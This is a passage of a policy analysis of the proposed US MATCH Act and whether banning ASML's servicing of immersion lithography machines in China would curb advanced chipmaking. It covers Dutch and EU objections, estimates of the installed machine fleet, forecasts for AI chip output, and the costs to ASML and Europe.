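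The complaint about unequal treatment is accurate, since the American ban on servicing advanced Chinese factories has no Dutch equivalent. But it is a better argument against Tokyo Electron, which competes with American companies in etching and deposition, than against ASML. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so none loses that service work to the Dutch. The argument against ASML has to rest on security, because American restrictions on other tools achieve less if the lithography machines used alongside them keep running.

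### The Dutch case

Sjoerdsma's main objection is to extraterritorial law. In his June answers to parliament, he wrote that each country is responsible for its own legislation and for the export controls its security requires. He said case-by-case licensing comes from the EU's dual-use regulation. He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and warned that broad measures could hurt chip companies' revenue and market position and make trade less predictable. He, the prime minister and the foreign minister had already made the point in the United States during a visit by the Dutch king and queen.

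Defending case-by-case review as a procedure does not settle whether ASML should service machines at SMIC. Sjoerdsma accepts the American concern about uncontrolled exports in general. The disagreement is over who decides and how many customers a refusal should cover.

His tone hardened in November. On the 26th he told members of parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", as Quell reported. He added that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and was working closely with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU. The same day parliament called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). A week later it decided to write to its counterparts in Washington, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen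 ASML te stoppen* (2026) called an unusual step. According to 葉, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also objected, saying that allies should settle export controls by consultation and not impose them on one another.

Sjoerdsma also said in June that the Dutch were in contact with other countries about the bill, but he would not give details. He named Germany among the countries with companies in the industry. Germany has a stake because the German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines.

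When asked whether European law could protect companies, he said it offers several ways to mitigate foreign extraterritorial rules, but declined to speculate about using any of them. Two are plausible. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which include American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act, but ASML would then have to break either European or American law, and it would still need light sources from San Diego. The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows tariffs and other countermeasures when a foreign country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act looks close to that definition because it gives allies 150 days to change their export policy. Member states would first have to agree by a qualified majority that it was coercion,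 and retaliation would not by itself restore ASML's right to service the machines.

Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree under which Beijing can list foreign organizations that help carry out what it considers unlawful extraterritorial measures. ASML could be listed if it stopped servicing machines in China on American orders.

### Do existing US rules already suffice?

Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that American and allied servicing is speeding up China's progress on its own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. He writes that existing US export rules "already offer a response".

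One existing rule, General Prohibition 10, does cover servicing, including by foreigners. It forbids anyone to service an item subject to US rules while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If a Chinese company had diverted such a machine to a prohibited factory, an ASML engineer of any nationality who knew this and repaired it could be breaking American law. The House committee's text suggests "clarifying" this prohibition as a way to control servicing, so the committee seems to think it already has some force.

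The prohibition would not stop all servicing, because it applies only when an item is subject to US rules and a violation is connected with that item. A 1980i that ASML delivered lawfully in 2020, with less than 25% American content, meets neither condition. ASML probably delivered many of its machines in China lawfully and with American content below that threshold.

To restrict more of the servicing, the Commerce Department would have to change its rules, which it can do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It could remove the Netherlands from the December 2024 exemption and so control most new electronic parts and many machines. It could also restore the full restriction on ASML's American staff. It would be harder to stop a Dutch engineer from servicing a Dutch machine with no American items involved, because the act mainly gives the department power over items and the activities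 of US persons. The MATCH Act's separate license for servicing would give a ban on that work a stronger legal basis.

The MATCH Act would also take away the department's choice. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that no later administration could undo the controls on its own. The current administration has been reluctant to claim the bill as its own in public. 葉 cites a senior European official as saying that when Europeans complained, the White House answered only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

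## Would a servicing ban stop advanced chip production in China, and who would pay for it?

A servicing ban would probably make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China over a year or more, but it is unlikely to end their production. Nobody has published measurements of how an immersion machine performs after ASML's support stops, so forecasts on both sides rely on engineering judgment and a few indirect cases. A ban on service alone would cost ASML fairly little. The company would lose more from the same bill's ban on new sales, and possibly from Chinese retaliation.

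### How many machines are at stake

The usual count of immersion DUV machines in China is 343. It comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to ban all immersion exports to China, and *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) brought it to wide attention in October. ASML made all 343, although the article's headline also mentions 270 ASML machines, which could suggest that other companies made the rest. A Chinese trade article, *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (芯智讯, 2026), divides the total into about 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 newer ones, and about 45 of the 1970i and earlier models.

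The count is an estimate of deliveries since 2012, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how many of the more capable machines still run. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 units of the 1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If so, two thirds of the 1980i machines are less than three years old, and many of their parts have years of use left. Every 1980i shipped from the Netherlands in 2025 needed a Dutch license, so officials must have approved many of them. ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm the estimates, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which used ASML data, found that most of the immersion machines the company sold in 2024 went to China.

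The figure of nearly 1,400 ASML machines in China, which has circulated since 2023, counts all the lithography and measuring machines the company had installed there, including dry DUV machines. A 2023 claim that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 came from a mistranslation. ASML explained in a correction to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) that 600 was its target for yearly production capacity worldwide.

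SMIC is the most visible example of a Chinese chipmaker that depends on immersion machines. It has used them to make 7-nanometer chips since 2022, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes those chips to stockpiled ASML equipment rather than a Chinese lithography breakthrough. SMIC's main customer for advanced chips is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI accelerators. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), most of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025 used silicon that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. As that stock runs out, Huawei needs more silicon from SMIC. Memory makers such as CXMT also use immersion machines.

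### What happens when support stops

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a servicing ban, estimates that specialized maintenance visits happen about every six months. It argues that with ASML's help the Chinese machines could run indefinitely, which would undermine every restriction on new ones. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, cited in Investing.com's *Can the MATCH Act trap China’s semiconductor ambitions?*, expect a maintenance freeze to cap China's advanced capacity. The House Select Committee on the CCP makes the more modest claim that factories need the toolmakers' support to keep production lines commercially competitive. That claim is easier to defend, but a factory with state backing can run an uncompetitive line for a long time.

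芯智讯 expects problems to emerge gradually after a cutoff, especially in advanced production.

Two articles from 2024, written when Bloomberg reported that the Dutch would let the service licenses lapse, estimated how long the machines would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that without maintenance and new parts they "may become inoperable by 2025". Graphien, a pseudonymous lithography specialist with decades of experience, wrote in *Lithography* that ASML's immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. He expected the restricted machines to work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", then fail one by one for lack of parts. He also thought Chinese companies might use the remaining months to stockpile.

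The machines kept running in 2025, but this doesn't refute either forecast, because both assumed a cutoff that probably never fully happened. In April 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) still contrasted the American ban on servicing with Dutch permission for it.

Factories that lost support would provide better evidence. The American restrictions on servicing began in October 2022, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. Losing American service evidently did not halt advanced production within a year. But ASML was still servicing its own machines, and the American cutoff was incomplete. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that US officials had licensed exports to SMIC after blacklisting it in 2020, and that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have shifted some sales from restricted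 Chinese companies to newer ones not yet on the list.

According to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026 that some of ASML's peers had stopped servicing machines and the factories using them were still running normally. He did not name the companies or the factories. If he meant etching or deposition machines, these cases are a poor guide to lithography, where Chinese toolmakers have made much less progress.

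Russia may be a closer comparison. A reader replying to Graphien pointed to a Dutch news report from September 2024 that Russian factories were getting spare parts for old ASML machines, apparently mostly through China. Old machines are a weak guide to how a 1980i would fare, but the case shows that ASML parts can reach customers it no longer serves. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese factories have also used grey-market parts and reverse engineering to upgrade their ASML machines. Diversion would be hard to police because, according to Graphien, most parts fit both the restricted and the unrestricted models.

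### How many machines would AI chips need?

Even a steep decline might leave China with enough working machines for its AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its accelerators. If a wafer holds 80 dies and only one in five works, the lowest yield the institute gives for SMIC's 5-nanometer process, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. An advanced chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, some of them repeated. At an assumed 100 exposures per wafer, Huawei would need 10 million exposures. The institute's theoretical maximum for one machine is 2.4 million exposures a year, so five machines could meet the target if they never stopped, and thirteen could meet it at a third of that rate.

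This is a rough calculation, and it leaves out the memory that AI accelerators also need. Still, thirteen machines is a small part of a fleet of about 300. If Beijing put AI chips first, factories could keep the best machines running with parts from those that print simpler chips, though recalibrating the machines afterwards without ASML would be difficult. A ban would therefore be more likely to slow the growth of AI chip production and disrupt ordinary chipmaking than to end AI chip production.

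Slower growth in China's chip production would still matter to the ban's supporters, who worry mainly about scale. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has only 1% to 2% of the chipmaking capacity of the United States and its partners, and the institute wants to keep that gap from narrowing.

In 2024, Graphien suggested a milder measure: ASML could keep servicing the restricted machines but send them a software update that reduced their alignment accuracy to 2.5 nanometers, about the level of the 1980i. A reader objected that Chinese engineers would find a way to reverse the update. The idea also looks less useful now, because the 1980i makes up most of the fleet and CTS considers it good enough for 7-nanometer chips.

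### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

Fouquet's main argument against a ban is that it would weaken control over the machines. He said at the Semafor event that ASML knows their condition because it services them, and that if it left, someone else would immediately start servicing them under another brand. 芯智讯 reports that he also said Chinese factories, once they learned to manage without ASML, would keep that ability even if the policy changed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites Reuters.

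Both men have a commercial reason to oppose the bill. Fouquet's argument also has a weakness, because Chinese factories would have less reason to pay for ASML's service now if others could replace it so easily. His warning that ASML would no longer know the condition of the machines is more convincing, though that knowledge has not enabled ASML to stop SMIC from making 7-nanometer chips on them.

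@lithos_graphein, an engineer with 30 years in the field and, judging by the name, the same person as Graphien, makes a more detailed case in *Lithography War* (2026). He argues that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers about 350 machines, worth over $25 billion, to service and take apart. He thinks the data the machines generate would be worth even more. ASML uses the data to improve its designs, and even the factories running the machines cannot see it. A Chinese company that took over servicing might gain access to it and learn how to build a competing machine.

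It is plausible but not certain that a new service company could unlock the data, and Chinese engineers can already take apart a machine that a factory is willing to sacrifice. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out, IO+ reported. His committee also doubts that restrictions would make Beijing try any harder. China has put an estimated $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund alone, and the committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use.

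Chiu goes further and thinks servicing itself helps Chinese toolmakers. This could happen if reliable ASML machines keep a factory earning money while its engineers test an unfinished Chinese machine alongside them. But those machines also give the factory little reason to depend on the Chinese one. @lithos_graphein considers immersion machines from Nikon, the Japanese toolmaker, as good as ASML's, but says they still cannot get into advanced factories. A ban would remove that obstacle for Chinese toolmakers by leaving factories with no alternative to their machines. Servicing may therefore help Chinese toolmakers learn while holding back their sales, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

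By late 2026, Chinese immersion machines could not replace ASML's. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had started producing them by July, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, citing The Information, reports that the first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT before the end of 2026. At the end of October, however, Chiu wrote only that leading chipmakers "may receive" one later in the year.

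Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The engineer @lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in December 2026, a cutoff could begin in the middle of 2027, and @lithos_graphein expects ASML's machines in China to run for many months after that. A ban would do most of its damage between when Chinese factories ran short of parts and when they could buy enough Chinese machines. That period would be short if the most optimistic forecast for China is right, but would last for years if the engineer is right.

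### What ASML would lose

China's share of ASML's business has been falling, partly because AI has increased demand elsewhere. According to WinFuture, China made up 41% of system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of total sales in 2026.

Servicing machines in China brings in a small part of ASML's sales. ASML does not publish its service revenue by country, but IO+ gives the usual estimate for China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. The company's sales figures support that estimate. Investing.com's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* puts China at about 29% of ASML's total sales, which for 2025 would be €9.5 billion. Dassen reports new machine sales of €24.5 billion worldwide, and China's 33% share of those comes to €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion would be service and upgrades, about 4% of ASML's total sales that year. Rounding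 in the percentages could move the €1.4 billion figure by a few hundred million euros. A ban that spared foreign-owned factories in China would cost ASML less.

The higher estimates include new machines. Bank of America expects ASML's revenue to fall by 14% to 15%, and its operating profit by 16% to 17%, if a ban covers all immersion sales to China and related services. Investing.com describes this as a gross estimate, which presumably means it leaves out anything ASML could recover by selling more machines elsewhere. Based on 2025 sales, the revenue loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, with at least two thirds of it from new machines. 芯智讯 at one point attributes the whole loss to servicing, which can't be right because it would be more than half of ASML's worldwide service revenue.

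The figure of up to $9 billion in IO+ is what ASML would lose if all its sales in China stopped, including those of dry machines. The bill's countrywide ban would stop only some of these sales, but its stricter controls on named chipmakers would stop many others, and Chinese retaliation could stop more.

ASML could absorb the loss of service revenue. Its service and upgrade business took in €3.29 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what the work in China appears to bring in over a year. Some of the large toolmakers told the House Select Committee on the CCP that they did not need the Chinese market for long-term growth, though the committee does not name them.

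### What China could do in return

Chinese retaliation could spread the cost well beyond ASML. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which supports a ban, expects China to respond with trade measures or export restrictions. IO+ names critical raw materials as a likely target, and reports that Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Graphien also expected Chinese chipmakers to take legal action, because they had bought the machines on the understanding that ASML would support the machines for life.

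The Dutch recently faced such retaliation. In September 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving operations to China. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's Chinese sites, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers that had no part in the dispute, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

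The cost is harder for Dutch ministers to accept because the United States has eased some of its own restrictions. The Economist notes that the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. Those sales also reduce what a servicing ban could achieve, since Chinese companies that can buy American AI chips depend less on SMIC's.
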